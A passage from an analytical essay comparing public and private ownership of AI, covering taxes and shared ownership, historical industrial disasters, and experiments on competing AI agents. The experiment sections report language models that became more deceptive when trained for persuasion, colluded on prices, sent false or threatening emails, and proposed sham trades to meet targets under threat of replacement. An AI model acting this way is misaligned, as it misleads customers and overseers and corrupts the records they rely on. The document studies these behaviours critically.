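Universal capital is harder to take away than a cash payment, because a government would have to seize people's property rather than revise a budget. Recipients could go to court, and wealthy shareholders might support them to protect their own property. Ownership can also give people votes on what a company does, which cash payments do not. Korinek and Lockwood add that broad ownership works as insurance, since it pays little if AI falls short of expectations and a great deal if AI transforms the economy.

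The design of universal shares could remove much of this protection. Growiec and colleagues want to bar people from selling or accumulating their shares, because otherwise ownership would become concentrated again. But shares that nobody can sell are a separate legal category, and a government could cancel them without threatening anyone else's property. If a public fund holds the shares, its managers cast the votes. The public funds that Senator Sanders and OpenAI have proposed would both have to settle who controls those votes.

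Property also depends on the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can rebuild them from her wages, but someone who lives entirely on shares has no other income if she loses them. Universal capital would therefore make honest courts more important than they are now.

Public services would have both strengths and weaknesses if labour were no longer needed. States built schools partly because they wanted educated workers, and that reason would disappear with the jobs. Services could still protect people from rising prices in a way that fixed cash payments would not. If AI businesses drive up the price of land and energy, a fixed payment buys less housing and heating each year, while a tenant in public housing still has a home. Services that everyone uses, including ministers' families, would also have influential defenders. But if machines ran the hospitals, there would be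 no nurses to strike against closures. A post-growth job guarantee would keep people employed, but a strike by workers whose labour nobody needed would put little pressure on the government.

Universal capital with real voting rights is the best option in this comparison, but the size of its advantage depends on the courts. A country could combine it with services that provide what AI businesses might make scarce.

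### What owners, voters and aligned AI could still do

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author describes as very rough, is the most detailed criticism of gradual disempowerment. It accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that humanity would therefore lose control, because humans own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition among copies may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. Competition also doesn't force anyone to let AI own property, since an investor can give an AI system complete freedom to make money and still keep the money.

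This is a good answer to the claim that people as a group must become poor. It is a much weaker answer for people who own nothing, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself predicts that economic power will become highly concentrated among a small number of humans. In that world, the fifth safety task would have failed because most people would have lost their influence, and the sixth would have failed because a few owners and officials would have gained it.

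Aligned AI could represent people's interests. Everyone might have an assistant that read every bill, explained who would gain from it and helped strangers organise against it. AI could also give the leaders of the main governments and AI companies truthful warnings that they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to negotiate with one another. This would prevent many failures caused by ignorance or poor coordination, but it would not give people anything to bargain with once employers no longer needed their labour.

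It also matters whose interests an AI system serves. A tax ministry's system might faithfully serve the ministry while the minister and the voters lost track of what it did. The British tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, yet the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. But kings noticed that they were losing this power, and they lost much of it through civil war, revolution and the fear of more, which suggests that people with real power tend to fight when they see it going.

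The critics are also right that a slow danger leaves time to learn. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recommends postponing much of the work until the problem becomes clearer. It also offers a guess, not based on data, that total human disempowerment despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Postponement is reasonable for designing tax rates, which a parliament can revise, but riskier for securing political power, because people would be losing their ability to respond.

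Lawyers who expect AI to become economically important have also put their trust in politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by observing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Nothing in economics implies that a parliament would repeal these rights, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that citizens might keep them all on paper while the people in office had less and less reason to act on their votes.

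Full automation may also never arrive. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that people may still want other people to provide some goods and services, however capable machines become. Growiec and colleagues' model predicts that if even a few essential tasks still need humans, the workers who do them will be highly paid. Those workers could also still strike, though it is less certain that they would do so for anyone else's benefit.

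### A tax, wider ownership or a new system

Protecting people's income requires a tax, which is an institutional reform, although the tax would eventually have to be much larger than any country has now and fall on capital instead of wages. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, places it among the fiscal inventions that followed major economic shifts, including the welfare state in the late nineteenth century, the modern income tax in the early twentieth and value added tax later. Countries adopted all of these while keeping private ownership and markets. However, governments and employers needed workers at the time, so the precedents show that such a tax is possible but not that people could keep it once they had lost their bargaining power.

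Protecting people's influence also calls for wider ownership, which modifies the economic system if the public's stake is large enough to affect what AI companies do. No distribution of shares can guarantee that the owners of AI won't capture courts and elections, so protecting influence calls for institutions that can resist capture too.

The argument gives little support to replacing private ownership with state ownership. A government that owned all the machines would receive the country's whole income without taxing anyone, a more extreme version of the oil state's position. Friedman's objection to combining economic and political power would apply in full. Supporters of state ownership could answer that democratic control would keep the government honest, but elections would then have to do this without strikes, private wealth and the government's need for taxes, which now also restrain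 it.

The strongest reason to act early is that workers still have leverage. *Position* urges governments to pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to do so, and the same reasoning applies to sharing ownership. A law could require AI companies to issue new shares to citizens whenever labour's share of national income fell below a set level, which would not require betting on full automation. The companies would give up nothing if labour's share stayed near 60 per cent. If it collapsed, citizens would already be entitled to company shares and would not have to campaign for them after losing the power to strike.

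## Experiments and simulations of competition

In race models, competitors cut safety when it helps them win. Researchers can test part of this assumption by making AI models compete and measuring how honestly they behave.

### Training a model to win customers, votes or attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of twenty people with different biographies, and El and Zou trained the writing model on the version that most of them preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the writing model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

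They then tested each trained model against its untrained self on 1,024 new items per setting. A gain of 5 points means that the trained model won 55 per cent of the contests instead of 50. A third model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for deception. Text feedback produced these results:

| Setting | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
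| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, despite instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent for Llama.

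These rises are easy to overstate. El and Zou's abstract reports 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, which on 1,024 products means about 27 misleading pitches instead of 23. The abstract pairs that figure with a 6.3-point gain in sales from a different training run, in which deception rose by only 5.7 per cent. The rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is harder to dismiss, since about 49 posts contained it after training, compared with 17 before. But when El and Zou described the audience by age, income and education instead of biography, the average rise in election disinformation disappeared, though populism and misleading sales pitches still increased.

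A simulated audience can show what a model learns from people's first reactions, but not what happens after the sale, when a customer might find that the watch case isn't silicone and return it. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise invented claims. They also asked real people to compare product descriptions, and the trained Llama model's descriptions won 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). This confirms that training made the descriptions more persuasive, but not that people preferred the deceptive ones.

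The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of competition either. Both versions of each training text came from the same model, so a monopolist could use the same procedure to sell more, and a ministry could use it to make its announcements more popular. The election results also count against blaming capitalism, since candidates would still compete for votes if the state owned every company.

Rules can limit this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election material, the company's system rejected the job, although it had no comparable block on training for sales. If the effect holds in larger models, it supports institutional reforms such as enforcing consumer protection law against misleading AI sales pitches. But it gives no reason to expect that a publicly owned company would do better if it trained on the same audience reactions.

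### When AI sellers stop competing

Weak competition can also cause harm. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit, and left notes for its next turn. The agents couldn't talk to each other, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they cooperate.

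Under the experiment's demand formula, if a unit costs 1 to make, two firms that each maximise their own profit in a single round will charge about 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92. Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One set reminded the agents that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales. Without that reminder, prices were higher and total profits came close to a monopolist's.

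To find out why, Fish and colleagues restarted the games from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a warning against price wars. The agent then charged substantially more, so fear of retaliation was probably part of the explanation. Prices also stayed above the competitive level when the researchers repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-5.2.

Reducing competition is therefore not always a safe remedy. A single profit-seeking owner of both firms would have set the monopoly price deliberately, and a public owner would have done better only by giving the agents a different goal. The result is also weak evidence that AI developers could learn to stop racing without an agreement. Each pricing agent saw its rival's price and could retaliate in the next round, whereas a developer may never learn that a rival has dropped a safety test.

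*Institutional AI* (2026) tested whether public governance rules could stop AI agents from colluding in a simulated market without changing ownership. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) reports that curbing the collusion took strict enforcement. It cautions that many experiments of this kind involve only two agents and fixed ways of interacting.

### AI agents that run businesses

Newer simulations let agents bargain, write to one another and manage stock for months of simulated time. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails from 20 simulations of one year each, involving 13 models, in which agents ran rival vending-machine businesses in the same place. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day and was scored on its own profit. The instructions neither encouraged nor forbade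 deception.

An AI judge and a program that checked claims against the simulation's records classified 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to collude. Every simulation produced some misaligned emails. In one, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 invited a rival to align prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water.

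False claims made up about two thirds of the misaligned emails, and many may have been mistakes. The main judge examined the reasoning behind 131 of them and found no confirmed intent to deceive, although it saw only summaries of that reasoning. Agents were often careless. They made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked against their own bank records.

Li and colleagues compared agents with and without rivals on profit but not on honesty, so the 12.6 per cent doesn't show how much competition added. Their other evidence on pressure is mixed. The odds that an agent would send a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if it had recently received one from the same rival. Falling revenue, their most direct measure of competitive pressure, had no detectable effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

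*MemeEconomy* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of competition because it tested the same models alone and in a tournament. Mistral Large's score for acknowledging its worst choices fell from 55 per cent in normal conditions to 31 per cent when its survival was at stake, and to 18 per cent against rivals. But Qwen3-235B and Mistral Small 4 behaved safely and won the tournament, so misconduct wasn't necessary for success.

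The best evidence on what rules can do comes from *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a coffee supply chain of two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, all run by AI agents. When the agents only had to maximise profit over 90 days, the paper found no misconduct by any of the eight models it evaluated as a roaster, and none of them messaged the rival roaster.

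They then told both roasters to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days or be replaced. GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed a sham exchange in which each firm would sell the other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram. Each would record $30,000 of revenue, although neither would be better off. A profit target of $8,000 led to a similar trick, because each firm could record its own sale as profit while listing the overpriced coffee it had bought as an asset. An accounting rule that wrote the coffee down to market value at the end of the run removed most of the gain. The table gives the number of runs, out of three, in which the rival roaster agreed to such an exchange.

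| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Profit target | Profit target with the accounting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning of an audit or a ban on fraud, also stopped the inflated trades. The firms had the same owners and the same rivals throughout, so this result favours institutional reform. But each combination was run only three times, and the accounting rule didn't end the gaming. Under that rule, two GPT-6 Astra agents stopped selling speciality coffee to retailers near the end and sold it to each other at the highest price it allowed.

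The agents given the revenue target were told that profit was irrelevant to their evaluation. The temptation came from a hard target backed by a threat, which a ministry can impose as easily as a board of directors can. A state-owned developer ordered to match a foreign model by a fixed date might have the same reason to falsify its test results.

None of these experiments with AI agents varied who owned the firms. Sugiura and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could rerun the coffee market with a public fund owning half of each roaster, or with the farmers owning the roasters. Fernández Salguero's comparison of a planner with a market can't fill this gap, because its design ruled out abuses by the planner.

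### People who role-play an AI race

People may react to rivalry differently from language models. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, studied Intelligence Rising, a wargame about the race to develop AI. Such games can reveal strategies a modeller would not have thought of. They are weaker evidence of how often people would choose them, because the players risk nothing and the scenario primes them to worry about particular things.

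The US research organisation RAND has run similar exercises. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article, describes six sessions from 2025 in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers. They learned that China had built an AI system that was closing the weaknesses that American intelligence used to enter Chinese networks. Cyberattacks on the United States and Taiwan followed, and the evidence pointed to China but did not prove it was responsible. Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or to use their remaining access before they lost it, though they knew little about what that system, or comparable American ones, could do.

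These players represented a government, not shareholders, and fear of falling behind still made them willing to take large risks, which agrees with the argument that competition can be dangerous without capitalists. The sessions had no comparison group that faced the same attacks without a rival state, so they can't show how much of the escalation came from rivalry. The players' ignorance also suggests that reliable information about what each side's systems can do could reduce the danger without a change in ownership.

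RAND's *Infinite Potential* covers another 26 games, played between April 2025 and May 2026, about the economic disruption that advanced AI might cause. The games usually had 10 to 16 players, including former officials, business leaders and AI policy experts. Players found no easy answer to competition with China, since faster adoption of AI could destabilise the United States while slower adoption could leave it behind economically and politically. They also worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. RAND recommends that governments learn to test the most capable models themselves instead of relying on what developers report, which is an institutional reform.

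### Mason's simulation of the end of capitalism

In *Will AI kill capitalism?*, the journalist Paul Mason (2026) describes a wargame that simulates the fate of the economic system in Britain. It has five factions: the state, established companies, workers, the American AI giants and China. Over six electoral cycles up to 2060, each faction chooses tactics that range from coexistence to a mass strike or a ban on corporate ownership of AI. The factions remember what failed before and can bear grudges. Mason played the game with people and also ran it tens of thousands of times on a computer with random variations (the Monte Carlo method). No matter how he changed the starting values, he writes, "I could not make it produce a stable capitalism by 2060".

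Running the game many times does little to establish whether the result is true, because repetition shows only how often an outcome follows from the rules, and Mason wrote the rules. One of them forces the state to ally with either domestic companies or the American giants if support for democratic and centrist government falls below 40 per cent. A different threshold, a state that could tax the giants effectively, or a different definition of stable capitalism might change the outcome. In 2015 Mason had also predicted a gradual move beyond capitalism, which makes it especially important for others to test his assumptions.

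His description of the game names the factions, some of their tactics and the 40 per cent rule. It gives no equations, probabilities or code, so readers can't rerun the game or find out which assumption drives the result. Other simulations of an automated economy are more open. New Consensus says all the assumptions and code of its simulator, CrashLab, are public. The research paper *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) sets out a model that separates the returns on robots from the profits foreign owners make on AI software, and tests which taxes can reach each.

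Even a fully published version of Mason's game would be mainly about who gets the income from AI. The economic system is an outcome of the struggle in the game, so he can't hold everything else constant and test whether capitalism or its replacement handles dangerous AI better. One finding could still matter for safety if others reproduced it. In almost all cases where the British state remained democratic, it sided with domestic business and workers against the American companies and accepted less capable AI as a result. A country that did this might keep more control over its own economy, but it would not slow the race between the United States and China.

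## The safety record of public and private owners of dangerous technology

None of the simulated markets had a public owner, but governments and companies have both run power plants, chemical works and weapons laboratories for decades. The fairest comparisons of their safety records are within one country, where both kinds of owner must obey the same laws.

### Public and private plants under the same rules

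Both local governments and companies run power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares how well each kind of owner obeys the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and 89 per cent of the utilities.

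They used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how public facilities differed from similar private ones. They allowed for each facility's size and past violations, the state and year, and income, unemployment and race in the surrounding county. The table gives their estimates.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any clean-air rule | 9% more likely | Yes |
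| Serious clean-air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Violations of drinking-water health standards | 14% more | Yes |
| Violations of water testing and reporting rules | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine for a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The absolute differences are small. About 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals broke some clean-air rule in a typical year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. A public water utility would have about one more health violation than a private one every 50 years, and one more testing or reporting violation every five or six. The testing and reporting violations matter most for the third safety task, giving overseers true information. A missed test is also usually the managers' fault,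 whereas a health violation can result from a polluted river no matter who owns the utility.

The result also has limits. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, the difference in clean-air violations was no longer statistically significant. A public hospital may be poorer than a private one because it treats patients whom nobody else will take, and county-level data can't fully correct for that. In an earlier study of water utilities, Wallsten and Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that the study's detailed results agree with theirs. In a 2015 Indiana University press release, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warned against treating the findings as a simple case for privatisation, which can reduce accountability. He suggested giving public agencies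 more help and stronger incentives to comply.

### When the state regulates itself

Konisky and Teodoro explain the difference by comparing what each owner loses by obeying a rule with what it risks by breaking it. In an invented example, a water filter costs $1 million. A company that does without it has a 50 per cent chance of losing $3 million in fines and business, an expected loss of $1.5 million, so it buys the filter. A city water department might have only a 25 per cent chance of the same loss, an expected loss of $750,000. That is less than the filter costs, and the department's manager would also have to persuade elected councillors to raise water bills to buy it, so she has good reason to put it off.

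Regulators have less reason to punish public owners than private ones. A fine on a city takes money from the residents whom the rule protects, and the Environmental Protection Agency cannot realistically shut down the US Navy. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, lost a series of court cases over its Tellico Dam, then persuaded Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

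Most of the public facilities in the study belonged to local governments, while federal and state officials enforced the rules. The conflict should be worse when one government owns the plant and employs the inspector. The US Atomic Energy Commission was in roughly this position. It owned the country's nuclear weapons factories, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, partly because of this conflict, and gave civilian reactors an independent regulator. The weapons sites passed to what became the Department of Energy, which still largely supervises its own nuclear safety.

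In 2001, Davies and Probst's *Regulating Government* described the department's nuclear sites as the worst hazardous waste problem in the United States. The sites' record doesn't isolate the effect of ownership, because they made weapons in wartime and during an arms race, and private contractors ran many of them for the government. But a civilian regulator with the power to close a plant might have objected to decades of dumping.

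Public ownership does let a minister order a laboratory to stop without first proving in court that it has broken a rule, a power that an ordinary regulator lacks. That would help with the fourth safety task, halting in time, as long as the minister heard about the danger and was willing to delay a project she might have promised to voters.

### Reactors that had to compete

A private owner answers to an outside regulator but profits from any cut in safety spending that the regulator misses. Around 2000, price-regulated US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices, and some policymakers feared that competition would increase the temptation to make such cuts. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares the change in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same period at those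 they kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected all reactors equally.

On average, safety improved at the reactors that changed hands, even as they generated more electricity. Writing on a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reported fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and lower radiation doses for workers. She suggests that competition gave owners a stronger reason to prevent shutdowns. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 above its running costs on each megawatt-hour, its owner loses $720,000 for every day it stands idle. A utility loses less if its regulator sets prices that cover its costs.

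Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and method. They found a much smaller improvement, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The two sides disagree about whether the sales improved safety, but neither found that the sales had made it worse.

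We can learn little about state ownership from these studies, because investors owned most of the utilities that sold the reactors. They test whether market competition makes private owners careless. Hausman also gives reasons not to apply the result everywhere. She could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent one. Her explanation also depends on a regulator strong enough to shut an unsafe plant. An owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs, because it has few future profits to protect.

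Evidence from reactor licensing also suggests that the regulator affects safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that US reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later reported fewer safety events. The reviewers may have found faults and had them corrected, though the paper's statistical controls can't rule out that other differences between the reactors explain the result.

Counts of reported events are an imperfect measure of safety because they also depend on how fully managers report. In France, where a state-controlled company runs the nuclear power stations, Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring made managers follow the reporting rules more closely but did not make them take more care. A closely monitored plant may therefore seem more dangerous because its managers report more honestly. The finding also means that a public owner's managers respond to outside scrutiny,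 at least in what they disclose.

### Four disasters and who knew the danger

Small violations may be a poor guide to catastrophes, so the worst accidents need separate attention.

| Disaster | Owner | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Soviet military | Anthrax escaped from a laboratory | At least 66 |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, a US company | Toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant | Thousands |
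| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet state | A reactor exploded during a safety test | About 30 within months, perhaps thousands from later cancers |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Airlines flying a Boeing design | Flight software pushed two aircraft into dives | 346 |

Four famous cases can't show which kind of owner has more accidents. They can show how information and authority failed under each.

When anthrax leaked at Sverdlovsk, the Soviet military did not tell even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. The spores escaped on 2 April, but doctors had no laboratory confirmation of anthrax until 11 April, by which time at least 20 people had died. Officials blamed contaminated meat and put up posters warning against it. If the military was developing weapons there, it also had a treaty violation to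 hide, because the Soviet Union had agreed in 1972 to give up biological weapons.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the accident from gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews with families. The team mapped where victims had been during the day and found that most had been in a strip about four kilometres long that began at the military laboratory. Farm animals had died further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind blew in that direction on 2 April, just before people began to fall ill. The team could not start work in the city until 1992, thirteen years after the leak and after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

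Chernobyl's operators also lacked information that Soviet specialists had. A 1983 test at another plant had shown that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power, but nobody properly warned the operators at Chernobyl. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, attributes the disaster to an internal event that human error made worse, but the operators made some of those errors without knowing how dangerous their reactor was. The Soviet government announced the accident two days after it happened, when monitors in Sweden had already detected the radiation.

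Boeing kept pilots of its 737 MAX in a similar position for commercial reasons. The company had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Boeing wanted airlines to switch to the new aircraft without expensive simulator training, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes congressional investigators' finding that Boeing withheld crucial information from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), its customers and pilots. Republicans on the House committee called the investigators' report partisan.

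At Bhopal, Union Carbide's own inspectors had warned in 1982 that the plant could have a serious leak, and a local journalist had published warnings. But when the gas escaped at night, people living nearby did not know what it was or how to protect themselves.

Outsiders uncovered the truth much faster in the Boeing case. Within 18 months, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure had received about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others for its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Private ownership does not explain the whole difference, because the Soviet Union was also a dictatorship that censored its press. But public ownership did not guarantee disclosure in democracies either. In December 1949, operators at Hanford, a US government plutonium site, deliberately released radioactive iodine as part of a secret military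 test. People living downwind did not learn about it until 1986.

### Who could have stopped them, and who paid

The operators at Chernobyl could have called off their test, but earlier attempts had failed and the managers wanted it finished. The regional grid controller then made them wait for hours because Kyiv needed the electricity, so a less prepared night shift ran the test. All of these people worked for the state and none owned shares, and the pressure on them came from production targets and a schedule.

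At Bhopal, managers had switched off the refrigeration for the stored chemical, and other safety equipment was out of service. The plant was losing money and Union Carbide wanted to dispose of it. Hausman expects private owners to neglect repairs in this situation. Indian public financial institutions held about a fifth of the subsidiary's shares, but this did not prevent the accident. A public fund's minority holding in an AI company might not prevent one either.

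The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX, but it had delegated much of the checking of the design to Boeing employees. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that about 15 more might follow over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first. China's regulator grounded the aircraft the next day, others followed, and the FAA grounded it two days after China. The House investigators blamed regulatory capture, meaning the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to supervise. A private owner can therefore also come close to regulating itself if the government lets it.

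The crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars, according to *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020). A 2021 settlement with US prosecutors included $500 million for the victims' families. The chief executive lost his job but left with pension benefits and shares worth about $62 million, so the company's losses did not fully fall on him.

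Union Carbide settled the Bhopal claims for $470 million in 1989, less than $1,000 for each of the more than half a million people compensated. The Indian government negotiated on behalf of all the victims, who had lost the right to sue separately. Private liability also had limits in Japan, a richer country. Tokyo Electric, which owned the Fukushima reactors, could not pay for the damage from the 2011 accident by itself, and the Japanese government took control of the company in 2012.

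After Chernobyl, a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director and two senior engineers to ten years in a labour camp, a far harsher penalty than any Boeing executive received. But taxpayers paid for the damage, and Ukraine and Belarus were still paying after the Soviet Union dissolved. The Russian government compensated families in Sverdlovsk, using the KGB's records to identify the dead. Public ownership made it possible to spread the cost across a whole country, but the organisation that caused the harm did not pay it.

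### Speed and secrecy in the Manhattan Project

The American project to build the atomic bomb, the usual precedent for a national AI project, shows that state ownership can speed up the development of a dangerous technology when leaders make it a high priority. The US Army took charge in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The government spent about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at once. It funded several ways of making bomb fuel at the same time because nobody knew which would work, a gamble few private investors would have taken. Private companies did much of the work under contract, including Union Carbide, which ran one of the uranium plants.

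Secrecy about the atomic bomb worked better against American politicians than against the Soviet Union, perhaps the rival it mattered most to keep out. Most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. By then the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the bomb's design, was passing information to the Soviets. A national AI project could also leave elected representatives knowing less than foreign spies.

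The project also tests the assumption that a developer without rivals will slow down. American scientists had begun work because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had evidence that Germany was nowhere near having one, yet the project continued at full speed. The war with Japan and the prospect of rivalry with the Soviet Union gave its leaders other reasons to hurry. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. In July 1945, some 70 scientists signed a petition about the use of the bomb, but it went through military channels and Truman probably never saw it.

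In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a risk similar to those feared from superintelligence. His colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. But the people who checked the calculation worked on the Manhattan Project themselves, and no independent body could examine their work or forbid the test. A company deciding alone whether its AI system might escape would have the same problem, though a regulator could at least demand to see its evidence.

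### China's state-steered AI companies

China's government directs its AI industry more than the US government does, but it does not own most of the important companies. In a 2017 national plan, it set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Private firms build many of the leading models, including DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba, which has shareholders around the world. China therefore provides better evidence about state direction of competing firms than about state ownership.

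State direction has delayed some releases. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, after new rules had taken effect and the government had approved it. The rules require companies to assess the security of public services and register their algorithms. They also require content to conform to official values, which gives the state a reason for caution that has little to do with preventing catastrophe. The rules exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so a dangerous model could escape during training or internal use before anyone had to submit it for approval.

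The Chinese government can also intervene abruptly in a private company. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. If officials believed an AI model was dangerous, they could probably stop its release just as quickly. But courts and voters can barely restrain the state, so China does worse on the sixth safety task.

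In other ways the Chinese state has pushed for speed. Its AI Plus policy of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through most of the economy by 2027 and 2030. Chinese companies have also published many of their models for anyone to download, and no regulator can recall those copies. Any slowness in Chinese development is hard to attribute to caution, because US export controls have limited the companies' access to advanced chips.

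This record supports the view that state direction changes what companies are careful about, but it doesn't establish that they take less risk of losing control of their systems. Better evidence that they do would be a case in which officials delayed a profitable and politically harmless model because tests had found dangerous capabilities.

### How far the record applies to AI

Reactors and aircraft became safer partly because people survived the accidents and studied them. Regulators grounded every 737 MAX after the second crash, but they could not shut down every copy of an AI system that had copied itself onto computers around the world. If the first catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it, whether the system's owner was public or private.

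A good safety record would also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose ten AI developers each work for five years without a catastrophe. Even if each had run a risk of nearly 6 per cent a year, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophe. Comparing owners would be harder still. Suppose five public and five private laboratories operated for ten years, with a yearly risk of 1 per cent for each laboratory in one group and 2 per cent for each in the other. We would expect an average of 0.5 catastrophes in the first group and 1 in the second, which is too few to identify the safer kind of owner.

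Hausman's mechanism may also be weaker for AI. A reactor that shuts down stops earning money at once, but a model with a hidden ability to design weapons may sell as well as a safe one. A regulator could create a similar incentive by suspending a model whenever its developer missed a required test. Suspension would work better on a company that depends on sales than on a state laboratory with a fixed budget, which is one safety argument for leaving developers private. The argument fails if the company can persuade the regulator not to act, as Boeing's influence over the FAA suggests it might.

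Current plans for nationalisation would therefore need an inspector who does not answer to the minister in charge of the laboratory and who has the right to see secret work and stop it. The same inspector could supervise private developers and collect reports of near misses, such as a model getting past its access controls in a test, from both public and private laboratories. Near misses are common enough to allow a comparison between owners, as unplanned shutdowns are for reactors. Bizet's finding is a reason to check the reports against the laboratories' computer records, since otherwise the owner that reports most honestly would seem the most dangerous.

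## How AI companies have behaved under commercial pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported serious near misses in 2026, after adopting legal structures that were supposed to let someone put safety ahead of profit. Those structures and the companies' responses to the near misses are evidence of whether private firms can restrain themselves while competitors press ahead. If they can, the safety case for changing who owns AI is weaker.

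### OpenAI's move away from non-profit control

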